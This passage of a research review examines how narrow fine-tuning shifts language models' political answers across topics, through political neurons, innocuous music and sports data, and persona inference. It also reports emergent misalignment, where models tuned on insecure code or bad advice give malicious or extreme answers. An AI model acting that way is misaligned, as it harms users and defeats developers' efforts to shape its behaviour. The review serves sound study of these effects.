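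*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models start from different positions on different topics. It compares models with American partisans. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models are to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most are between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. A model therefore has less room to move left in a tuning experiment on climate policy than in one on immigration.

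### The training answers were not equally partisan

The training answers also leaned further on some topics than on others. For each topic, the next table compares the bias score of IdeoINST's right-wing answers, as labelled by GPT-4, with Llama 2's score after training on them.

| Topic | Score of the right-wing training answers | Llama 2's score after tuning on them |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | +0.86 | +0.86 |
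| Economy | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| Immigration | +0.87 | +0.88 |
| Race | +0.50 | +0.51 |
| Gender | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| Science | +0.34 | +0.34 |

The match is almost exact, and it is about as close for the left-wing versions. Llama 2 moved less on science than on the economy partly because the science answers were milder. GPT-4 labelled 64% of the right-wing science answers as neutral. The small shift therefore doesn't show that a model's answers about science are harder to change.

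Part of the match may come from memorization, because the same-topic tests apparently reused questions from the training data. But GPT-3.5 scored +0.69 on race and +0.49 on gender, further right than the answers it was trained on, so it did more than reproduce them.

### Overlapping topics and beliefs that go together

Differences in starting position and training data affect the size of a shift, but they do not explain why training on one topic affects another at all. Overlap between topics is one possible reason. Chen and colleagues reduced this overlap by filtering the questions, but the remaining spread was large. Training on gender moved Llama 2 by 1.25 points on the economy, although the two topics share little subject matter. To measure how much overlap contributes, the researchers would have had to repeat the tuning without the filter, or with a stricter one that also checked the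 answers.

The bias may also spread because partisan positions tend to appear together in the text that models learn from. Americans who argue online for gun rights often argue for lower taxes too. Learning this association during pretraining helps a model predict what follows an argument for gun rights. Fine-tuning the model on answers that favor gun rights may then make it more likely to express the associated positions as well.

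Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested a version of this idea using a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A statistical analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups, so that ratings tended to rise and fall together within a group but not between groups. One group concerned ghosts, astrology and similar beliefs. Another contained six partisan statements about gun control, global warming, unions, the death penalty and the US deficit.

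The researchers first tried this without any training, by giving GPT-3.5 a person's demographic details and having it predict the person's ratings. Its predictions were off by 1.70 points on average. Adding the person's opinion on one statement reduced the error to 1.34 for other statements in the same group, but only to 1.67 for statements in a different group. GPT-3.5 must have already associated the related beliefs, since this test didn't change its weights. The result was similar when the prompt expressed each opinion both as agreement with a statement and as disagreement with its opposite, so the model was not just copying a rating.

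They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict people's ratings of a single statement and tested it on other statements.

| Tuning | Average error, supernatural statements | Average error, partisan statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 1.41 |
| On a statement from another group | 2.31 | 1.35 |
| On a statement from the same group | 1.29 | 1.25 |

Tuning on one supernatural belief halved the error on other supernatural beliefs. For the partisan statements, the difference between the two kinds of tuning is in the expected direction but only 0.10 points. The experiment also trained the model to predict the views of many people who differed, whereas Chen and colleagues trained a model to take one side. The results support the idea that training on one belief affects others that people tend to hold with it, though the evidence is clearer for supernatural beliefs than for political ones.

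Models do not always combine positions as partisans do. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Mistral Large takes liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing, and different models are partisan on different issues. A model's answers probably depend on both a general leaning and what it has learned about each issue, because such combinations would be hard to explain with a single left-right setting.

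A more direct test would change the pretraining text. Researchers could train two small models from scratch, one on text in which views on guns and taxes are correlated and one on text in which they are unrelated, and then fine-tune both to favor one side on guns. If the correlation in the text causes the bias to spread, only the first model's answers about taxes should shift.

Graham and colleagues found that even text with no openly partisan content can cause spread. They cite two further explanations from research on models that start behaving badly in general after narrow training. One is that a model can fit the examples more easily by adopting a whole character than by learning a rule for one subject. The other is superposition, in which a model represents several features with the same neurons, so strengthening one feature also strengthens others. Both explanations could be true, and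 both are compatible with the idea that positions appear together in the training text.

### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some neurons affect a model's leaning on every topic, while others affect it on only one. Tuning on a single topic would then shift the model's leaning on other topics too, because it changes both kinds of neuron.

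Researchers used IdeoINST to fine-tune two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For every topic, they made a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model. They then ran both versions on the same text and compared each neuron's activations.

A neuron's score measures how differently it behaves in the two versions. The score is the square root of the average squared difference between the neuron's activations in the two versions, taken over all the tokens of the answer. Suppose a neuron's activations on three tokens are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the right-wing version and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 in the left-wing one. The differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their squares average 0.083, and the neuron's score is 0.29.

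For each topic, Zhang and colleagues selected the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called a neuron general if it was selected for all six topics, and topic-specific if it was selected for a given topic but not for all six. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, and most were in the layers closest to the output.

The two shares add up to 5% because that was the cut-off, so the total doesn't measure how many political neurons a model has. But about 87% of the neurons selected for a topic were also selected for the other five, whereas six random selections of 5% would have almost no neurons in common.

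The name "topic-specific" is misleading, however. Only neurons selected for all six topics count as general, so a neuron selected for five still counts as topic-specific. The 0.65% therefore includes neurons that respond to several topics as well as those that respond to only one.

The overlap may also have a cause unrelated to politics. The score does not adjust for how active a neuron usually is, so a neuron with large activations could show large differences after any kind of tuning. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by comparing two versions tuned on a non-political contrast, such as formal and informal answers. If the same neurons had scored highest, it would be wrong to call them political.

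### Copying activations into the untuned model

A difference in activations does not prove that a neuron affects the model's answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested for an effect. They recorded the selected neurons' activations in a right-wing version of the model and inserted them into the untuned model while it was writing, changing nothing else. GPT-4o mini then labelled each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning, with no neutral option.

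Copying the general neurons' activations moved the untuned models to the right on all topics. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic markedly affected that topic and slightly affected the others. The researchers attribute the effect on other topics to slight overlap between topics in the data, but neurons shared by several topics could also cause it. The pattern appeared in all four models, and the general neurons also shifted answers to the political compass test and a second online quiz.

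This is better evidence than the activation scores, because the researchers changed the neurons and observed the result. But the general set was almost seven times as large as the topic-specific one, and copying more of a right-wing model's activity should have a broader effect regardless of what the neurons do. Copying an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful comparison, but Zhang and colleagues describe such a comparison only for their next experiment.

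### Freezing neurons to reduce the spread

If the general neurons cause the spread, preventing them from changing during training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the right-wing tuning with only the general neurons' output weights frozen. In a control run, they froze randomly selected neurons instead.

They measured spread by taking the shift on each of the five topics outside the training data, squaring the shifts, averaging them and taking the square root. Zero means that the other topics did not move. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

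| Training topic | Spread after ordinary tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Zhang and colleagues report that freezing the general neurons reduced spread by about 20% on average. For three of the four models, including this one, that figure matches the drop in points on the scale, which here was from 0.63 to 0.42. The proportional reduction is about a third for this model and up to 40% for the others, so most of the spread remained. In this case, spread fell least in models trained on science, from 0.55 to 0.51.

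The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, because spread fell in all 24 combinations of model and training topic. Individual figures are less certain. Freezing random neurons raised the spread from race by 0.20, as much as freezing the general neurons reduced spread on average, which suggests that results can vary considerably between training runs.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the frozen models still shifted as intended on the topic they were trained on, and their answers stayed as grammatical and relevant as those of ordinarily tuned models. The researchers did not test whether the models kept other abilities, such as reasoning, or whether freezing also limits the spread of bias from left-wing tuning.

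When the researchers froze more neurons by widening the cut-off from 5% to 25%, the average spread for Llama 3.1 rose from 0.42 to 0.58, close to the 0.63 of ordinary tuning. They suggest that a wider cut-off separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger set includes all the neurons frozen before, so it should have blocked at least as much of the change. Training may instead have produced the same general shift through the unfrozen weights, including those outside the feed-forward networks. If so, a viewpoint can spread through the neurons that Zhang and colleagues found, but also through other weights when those neurons are frozen.

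## Can training data without open political content shift political answers?

Chen and colleagues trained models on answers that openly took a side on issues such as gun control. Graham and colleagues report that harmless-looking data, such as advice on pricing or staff disputes, can also shift a model's political answers, even on subjects the data never mentions. They call this ideological generalisation.

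### What the training data contained

The researchers tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on one dataset of 50 to 200 examples at a time. The largest has 200 technical questions about economics, such as what the best tax base is. Claude, Anthropic's model, answered each question in three ways, all in the style of a textbook. On the tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses the harm that taxes on capital do to investment, the left-leaning one stresses the concentration of wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. Another version of this dataset uses a chatbot's usual tone, and a separate, more practical dataset has 62 questions about business and finance.

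The music data has 100 short questions about taste. One version answers them as a fan of country music, and the other as a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. Another pair of versions contrasts a classical music snob with someone who enjoys everything. The workplace data has about 50 answers from a human resources adviser who tends to treat individual complaints as signs of systemic problems. Of the three food safety datasets, one gives accurate advice, one gives accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, and one gives pseudoscience.

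Some of this training data is more political than it looks. Left and right disagree about taxing capital, and the workplace answers include positions on pronouns and pay gaps. The music answers are a better test, although the country fan recommends songs with lyrics that "aren't filthy". Graham and colleagues had six other language models score the music answers, with neutral as an option. The models often chose neutral, but when they picked a side, they agreed with the researchers' labels 91% of the time.

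### Breadth: how many topics shift

Breadth is the range of untrained topics on which tuning shifts a model's answers. A model judge scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a positive shift means a move to the left, the opposite direction from the bias score. For each question, the researchers subtract the untuned model's average score from the tuned model's, then average the differences within a topic. On criminal justice, for example, the untuned model scores 0.65 and the right-leaning economics version 0.33, a shift of -0.32. A topic counts as shifted if its average shift differs significantly from zero.

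Across ten topics, including medicine, education and history before 1900, the average shift was -0.186 after training on right-leaning economics and +0.168 after left-leaning economics. Other figures in the same paper put the size of both shifts at 0.20. Higher scores are further left, and the untuned model averages 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint, so tuning moved it to about 0.4 or 0.75. Training on business and finance answers produced shifts of -0.135 and +0.131, and workplace advice produced +0.152. The published results for the music fans average -0.22 for country and +0.15 for pop, indie and hip-hop, so training on 100 remarks about songs had about as much effect as training on 200 answers about economics.

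Scores on everyday topics such as food and leisure mostly moved in the same directions, but less. On questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, economics tuning moved the scores by only 0.02 to the right and 0.05 to the left.

GPT-4.1 was scoring its own tuned versions, so Graham and colleagues had three other models score the same answers. The models' scores nearly always agreed on the direction of a shift but less often on its size. After economics tuning, Claude Sonnet 5's scores showed a larger shift to the right than to the left, while GPT-4o's showed the reverse. The results therefore can't establish which side's data shifts answers more.

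The effect may be weaker when questions are further from the training topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training on openly liberal or conservative conversations shifted answers less on questions less related to the training data, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### The balanced version also moved right

The economics experiment includes a good control, a model tuned on the balanced answers to the same 200 questions. It also moved to the right of the untuned model, by an average of 0.05, and the shift was significant on all ten topics. The table compares the versions on several measures. The judged scores for GPT-4.1 are approximate because they come from adding the published shifts to the untuned average.

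| Measure | Untuned | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, judged score (0 right, 1 left) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, left-leaning choices between two options | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans (OpinionQA) | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4.1, economic score on the political compass | -8.4 | -4.0 | -3.5 | -10.0 |
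| GPT-4.1, social score on the political compass | -8.1 | -6.6 | -5.7 | -9.5 |
| Gemma 3, judged score (0 right, 1 left) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. A simpler explanation is that training on balanced answers made the model more balanced. The untuned models start left of centre on every measure in the table except the compass's social score, where they start on the libertarian side. In each case, the balanced version is closer to the middle.

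The right-leaning slant shifts GPT-4.1's judged scores by 0.15 and the left-leaning slant shifts them by 0.25, when measured from the balanced version instead of the untuned model. On the compass, the right-leaning version is slightly to the left of the balanced one.

The effect was smaller on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Its score shifted by -0.04 after training on right-leaning economics, +0.09 after left-leaning economics and -0.06 after balanced economics, so the right-leaning slant added no rightward shift beyond that of balanced economics. The difference between -0.04 and -0.06 could be due to chance, because the researchers report only one training run for each version in this comparison. The training may also have been too mild, since the shifts grew when they used a larger adapter or trained for longer.

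Forced choices give stronger evidence that the slant matters, but the results depend on the order of the options. The right-leaning version of GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 62% of the time when it came first and only 23% when it came second. The figures in the table average both orders. If the researchers had always put the right-leaning option first, as they did originally, the shift to the right would have looked about 40% larger.

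The changes on OpinionQA, a set of Pew survey questions, are small, partly because supporters of the two parties answer many questions similarly, which limits the possible gap. Training on right-leaning economics moved the model's answers closer to Republicans' without moving them away from Democrats', so the model became less one-sided rather than clearly conservative.

The music data had a larger effect. The country version ended up 0.06 closer to Republicans than to Democrats, and in the right-authoritarian quarter of the compass. On a German voting-advice quiz, its agreement with the AfD, the most right-wing party in the German parliament, was 89%, compared with 24% for the untuned model. A move towards the centre can't explain these results, which are the best evidence that data without open political content can give a model a political slant. However, there was no balanced music version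 for comparison.

### Amplification: tuning compared with examples in the prompt

A model may already associate certain views on economics with views on crime or education. If so, few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the prompt, might be enough to bring out those associations. Amplification is the difference between the tuned model's shift and the shift that few-shot prompting produces in the untuned model.

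Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers in the prompt and told the model to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different selections. The table gives the average shifts, with the ten untrained topics combined.

| Training data and test topic | Tuned model | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | -0.26 | -0.21 |
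| Right-leaning, other topics | -0.20 | -0.01 |
| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning, other topics | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Prompting reproduced most of the effect on economic topics. On other topics, it reproduced about three quarters of the shift to the left but almost none of the shift to the right, so amplification there is about 0.19 for right-leaning data and 0.04 for left-leaning data.

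The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a way to preview, with little compute, which direction tuning will move a model. This worked for the left-leaning economics examples, but the right-leaning examples would have misled a developer about criminal justice. Including them in the prompt moved the answers 0.11 to the left, while tuning on them moved the answers 0.31 to the right.

The two models also differ in both method and amount of data. The tuned model went through 200 examples four times during training, while the prompted model saw five examples. Putting all 200 in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from changing the weights and how much from the amount of data.

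### Mixing in general data

Developers could try to dilute a hidden slant with ordinary training data. Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics examples with 200 general ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning version still shifted on all ten topics, by an average of 0.10, about half as much as before. The right-leaning version shifted by an average of only 0.02, and the shift was significant on just two topics, the environment and science.

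The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1's original lean may explain the difference. The untuned GPT-4.1 also wrote the general answers, so training on the mixture partly taught the model to keep behaving as it had before. Answers from another source might have diluted the slant less. An equal amount of general data is also far more than a developer who suspects nothing would think to add.

### Stronger ideology or weaker restraint?

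Some of the tuned models gave extreme answers, such as linking race to intelligence or defending political violence. To measure this, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones. A judge scored how extreme each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right test | Hard-left test |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.09 | 0.11 |
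| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Training on right-leaning economics raised the hard-left score by as much as the hard-right one. A conservative outlook would not explain this, because it would not make a model more sympathetic to communist revolution. The balanced version also scored higher on both tests, which suggests that tuning weakened the model's resistance to extreme ideas from either side. Ideology still plays a part, since right-leaning music raised the hard-right score far more than the hard-left one, and workplace advice raised only the hard-left score.

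The researchers later repeated the hard-right test with five answers per prompt instead of three. The right-leaning economics version scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29, the untuned model 0.14 and the left-leaning one 0.12. The increase after left-leaning economics in the first test may therefore have been noise. The right-leaning slant appears to raise the score beyond the effect of economics tuning in general.

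The scoring also exaggerates extremism. The judge rates how firmly an answer resists an extreme idea, and the extremity score is 1 minus that rating. An evasive answer, or a refusal without a reason, scores between 0.4 and 0.6 even if it contains nothing extreme. Music training used very short answers, so some of the increase may come from the model no longer explaining its objections.

Counting only the clearly extreme answers would avoid this problem. Graham and colleagues report this count for two models tuned on questions and answers published by American think tanks. The share of answers scoring at least 0.7 rose from 0.4% for the untuned model to 24.7% for the model tuned on right-leaning text and 5.1% for the one tuned on left-leaning text. The average political shifts were only 0.07 to the right and 0.11 to the left, so a small average shift can accompany many extreme answers. But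 the think tanks wrote openly about policy, so this does not test innocuous data.

### Sports teams

Terry used data with even less political content. Every example is a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with only a team name. Terry trained one version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on 99 answers naming Southern teams, and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry then asked nine political questions, such as how much the model supports gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely numbers.

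The untuned model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both tuned models spread their probability more widely, and in similar ways. They sometimes answered 1 for support for gay marriage, where the untuned model almost always answered 9. Their answers also showed more support for gun rights, usually a conservative position, and for abortion, usually a liberal one. Neither model moved clearly towards its region's politics, although Terry had expected both to.

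When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings, some explanations were incoherent or contradicted the rating. After giving gay marriage 1 out of 9, the Southern model sometimes wrote that its answer should have been a 9. Terry suggests that much of the change may be noise, or that the models had just learned to state opinions instead of denying that they have any. The format could also have caused the wider spread, because the models learned to give almost a hundred different answers to the same question.

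In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other arts. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 15.9% of unrelated test questions on average. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, had much less effect, so learning to voice opinions can't explain every result of this kind.

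Sports teams may reveal less about politics than music does. A Southern team has fans of every political persuasion, and a team's name alone gives no reasons or tone of voice. Terry's description of the coastal data also doesn't exclude Southern states with a coast, such as Florida, so the coastal and Southern datasets may overlap. The models also differ, so tuning GPT-4.1 on the sports data and Qwen on the music data would show whether the data or the model accounts for the different results.

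### Does the model infer who wrote the data?

The leading explanation for these shifts is that training changes what sort of person the model writes as. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this idea most fully. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. Each new training answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

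Suppose the model begins with odds of 1 to 4 that the assistant is conservative, and that a conservative is twice as likely as anyone else to give a certain kind of answer about taxes. One such answer in the training data raises the odds to 2 to 4, and five raise them to 32 to 4, a probability of 89%. The model would then also answer questions about policing as a conservative would, although none of the examples mentioned policing.

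Some of the results from Graham and colleagues fit this explanation. Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's tone kept the arguments but reduced the shift to the right from 0.20 to 0.13, as if the new tone implied a less conservative writer. The classical music model answered like a snobbish professor, taking right-wing positions on race and gender but moving left on the environment. Training on accurate food answers in a wellness tone made the model less likely to challenge users who described delusions or dangerous health plans, and its pushback score fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

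Stronger evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers first saw this when GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Marks and colleagues add that the model does not become broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code during training, since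 writing the same code on request does not imply a malicious character.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or machine-written phrasing of a text must therefore matter as well as its theme. This result is compatible with the inferred-author explanation, because a story about a villain gives little reason to think that the assistant is one. People wrote the answers used in the think-tank experiment, which suggests that political shifts don't require machine-written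 phrasing.

The few-shot prompting results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the model only had to infer who was writing, five right-leaning examples should have moved its answers on other topics, but they had almost no effect. Graham and colleagues suggest that prompting can't override safety training. That may be true of questions about race, but safety training is less likely to block a mildly conservative answer about education.

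Tuning on economics even affected choices between physical directions. The right-leaning model chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the untuned model and 42% for the left-leaning one. Conservative writers have no particular reason to prefer clockwise or starboard, so training may instead have strengthened an association with the word "right", which would be a simpler process than inferring a conservative character.

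The shifts might also occur because a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. This explanation does not require the model to infer an author. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that general misbehaviour was more stable and efficient than misbehaviour limited to the narrow task. The same could be true of political slant, which would be compatible with the general political neurons that Zhang and colleagues describe. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, adds that the theory may fit future models less well as post-training grows.

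In a conference poster, Graham and colleagues say that they don't yet know the mechanism. They described characters such as the snobbish professor after seeing the answers, and it is easy to find a character who fits a mixed set of opinions. A stricter test would have people read only the training data, describe its likely author and predict the shift on each topic before anyone tunes the model. The inferred-author explanation would gain support if those predictions were more accurate than ones based only on whether the data leans left or right.

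## How do controlled tuning experiments separate the sources of a bias?

Tuning experiments show that a small dataset can give a model a political lean, but they don't show whether an ordinary assistant's lean comes from pretraining, post-training or chance differences between training runs. To separate these sources, researchers change one part of the training, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the answers change by more than they would between repeated runs of the same training.

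### Measuring chance first

When researchers train an adapter, the random seed sets some of its starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose a model has an average bias score of -0.40 after tuning on one dataset and -0.30 after tuning on another, with three seeds for each. If the runs on the first dataset give -0.41, -0.40 and -0.39, and the runs on the second vary as little, the difference of 0.10 almost certainly comes from the data. If the runs on the first dataset instead give -0.60, -0.40 and -0.20, the difference could easily be due to chance.

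With three seeds per dataset, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation between seeds multiplied by the square root of 2/3, which gives 0.008 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. With so few runs, a difference should be nearly three times its standard error before a researcher treats it as real. A researcher with only one run per dataset can't calculate a standard error.

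### A two-by-two example

Cross-tuning means tuning each of two base models on each of two datasets. These are invented bias scores, each averaged over several seeds:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | -0.40 | -0.30 |
| Base B | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Switching from base A to base B raises the score by 0.50 on either dataset, so that difference is due to the base. Switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 raises it by 0.10 with either base, so that difference is due to the data. The interaction is the difference between the data's effects on the two bases, and here it is zero. If base B had scored +0.50 on dataset 2, the data would have raised A's score by 0.10 and B's by 0.40. The interaction would then be 0.30, and a single number could not describe the effect of the data because it would depend on the base.

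The finding that pretraining matters five times as much as fine-tuning depends on which bases and datasets the researcher picked. If dataset 2 were strongly conservative and gave scores of +0.40 and +0.90, the data would account for 0.80 and the base still for 0.50. If base B were closely related to base A and scored -0.38 and -0.28, the base would account for only 0.02. A cross-tuning experiment measures how much these bases differ and how much these datasets differ. It shows which source matters more in general only if the bases and datasets are typical of those that developers choose between.

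### Cross-tuning on cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They tested 32 such biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. If the model answered 40% without the anchor and 60% with it, the score would be (60 - 40)/60, or 0.33. Scores run from -1 to +1, and a negative score means the model's answer moved in the opposite direction to that expected of people.

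The two bases were OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, an older Google model. Both have public training data, and their released assistants had opposite scores on some biases. The OLMo assistant was trained on Tulu 2, a collection of conversations, and the T5 assistant on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base on each dataset with three seeds, using large adapters. They sampled 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples to match the size of Tulu 2.

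They describe the variation between seeds as moderate, but it was large for some biases. OLMo's three runs on Tulu 2 scored -0.53, -0.44 and +0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who had only the third run would have reported the opposite result from the other two. The same three models scored 45% or 46% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so models of similar ability can have different biases. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between these runs averaged 0.10, about as large as the average bias (0.11).

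Averaging over seeds removes some of this noise. The published averages are enough to repeat the two-by-two calculation for each bias, as here for four of them:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan | Effect of base (T5 minus OLMo) | Effect of data (Flan minus Tulu 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | -0.20 | -0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 | -0.38 | -0.04 |
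| Loss aversion | +0.19 | -0.09 | +0.17 | -0.02 | +0.02 | -0.24 |
| Mental accounting | -0.21 | +0.14 | +0.08 | -0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and framing depend almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion depends on the fine-tuning data. For mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its label), Flan raised OLMo's score by 0.35 and lowered T5's by 0.10, so the average effect of the data describes neither model. Across all 32 biases, the base model had the larger effect on 18, the data had the larger effect on 13, and they tied on one. The average effect size was about 0.10 for the base model and 0.07 for the data, and variation between seeds alone would produce about 0.05.

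Itzhak and colleagues compared all the biases together, treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space. They tested whether models with the same base lay closer together than models with the same tuning data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is a model's average distance to the other group minus its average distance to its own group, divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means no grouping.

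| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Of the two groupings, by base and by tuning data, only grouping by base did better than chance. When the researchers used separate scores for each of 200 scenarios per bias, both groupings beat chance, and grouping by base again scored higher (0.066 compared with 0.034). They conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that fine-tuning only adjusts them. The comparison supports ranking pretraining above fine-tuning, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, so much of the difference between any two models came from neither source.

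### What counts as the effect of pretraining

OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same design on two different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

Both base models scored close to zero on belief bias before tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. The scores before tuning are weak evidence about whether the bias came from pretraining, because the untuned models got 29% and 23% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and a model that is mostly guessing will show little bias of any kind.

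As a further check, the researchers applied the same analysis to six assistants that other groups had built by tuning Llama 2 or Mistral on Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These groups had fully tuned the models instead of using adapters, and the two bases are closer in size than OLMo and T5. The assistants again grouped by base. However, all three Mistral models came from one source and the Llama models came from two others, so differences in the sources' training recipes may explain part of the result.

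### Why partisan data can still have a strong effect

Chen and colleagues moved Llama 2's bias score on the economy by 1.54 using about 1,000 one-sided answers. This is compatible with the results from Itzhak and colleagues, because Flan and Tulu 2 are both general instruction-following collections, and nobody wrote either of them to make a model more or less loss-averse. In the invented example, Flan and Tulu 2 correspond to the two datasets that differ by 0.10, while a left-wing and a right-wing dataset correspond to the two that differ by 0.80.

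Cognitive biases may depend less on fine-tuning data than political views do. A training answer can state a position on gun control outright, and the model can learn to repeat it. Anchoring, a cognitive bias, appears only in the difference between answers to two prompts, so few training examples would teach it directly.

A political version of the experiment could fine-tune two base models on four datasets (one left-wing, one right-wing and two general), with several random seeds for each combination. Researchers could then compare the effect of deliberate slant with the effect of choosing one general dataset over another.

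### Reward models trained on true and false statements

Another way to look for the source of a bias is to remove a suspected cause and see whether the bias remains. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. A reward model gives each answer a single score, higher for better answers. Developers train it on pairs of better and worse answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model favours one side, the assistant may learn to do so as well.

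Fulay and colleagues first tested three existing reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements about the same topic, one left-wing and one right-wing. All three gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. These models had learned from human preferences, so the raters' politics could explain the lean. To rule this out, they trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used Pythia, a family of base models with public pretraining data, in three sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The four training datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions, and obvious facts written by other language models.

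The researchers searched for political content using keywords, checked the matches by hand, and removed the political content. It made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others. They trained reward models for all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, using five different splits of the data for each. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still scored left-wing statements higher on average than right-wing ones, usually by more in the larger models.

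One possible explanation is that some political content survived the search, although a second check by GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples from each dataset also found little. The definition of political content is also debatable. For example, the science questions originally included 35 about climate change.

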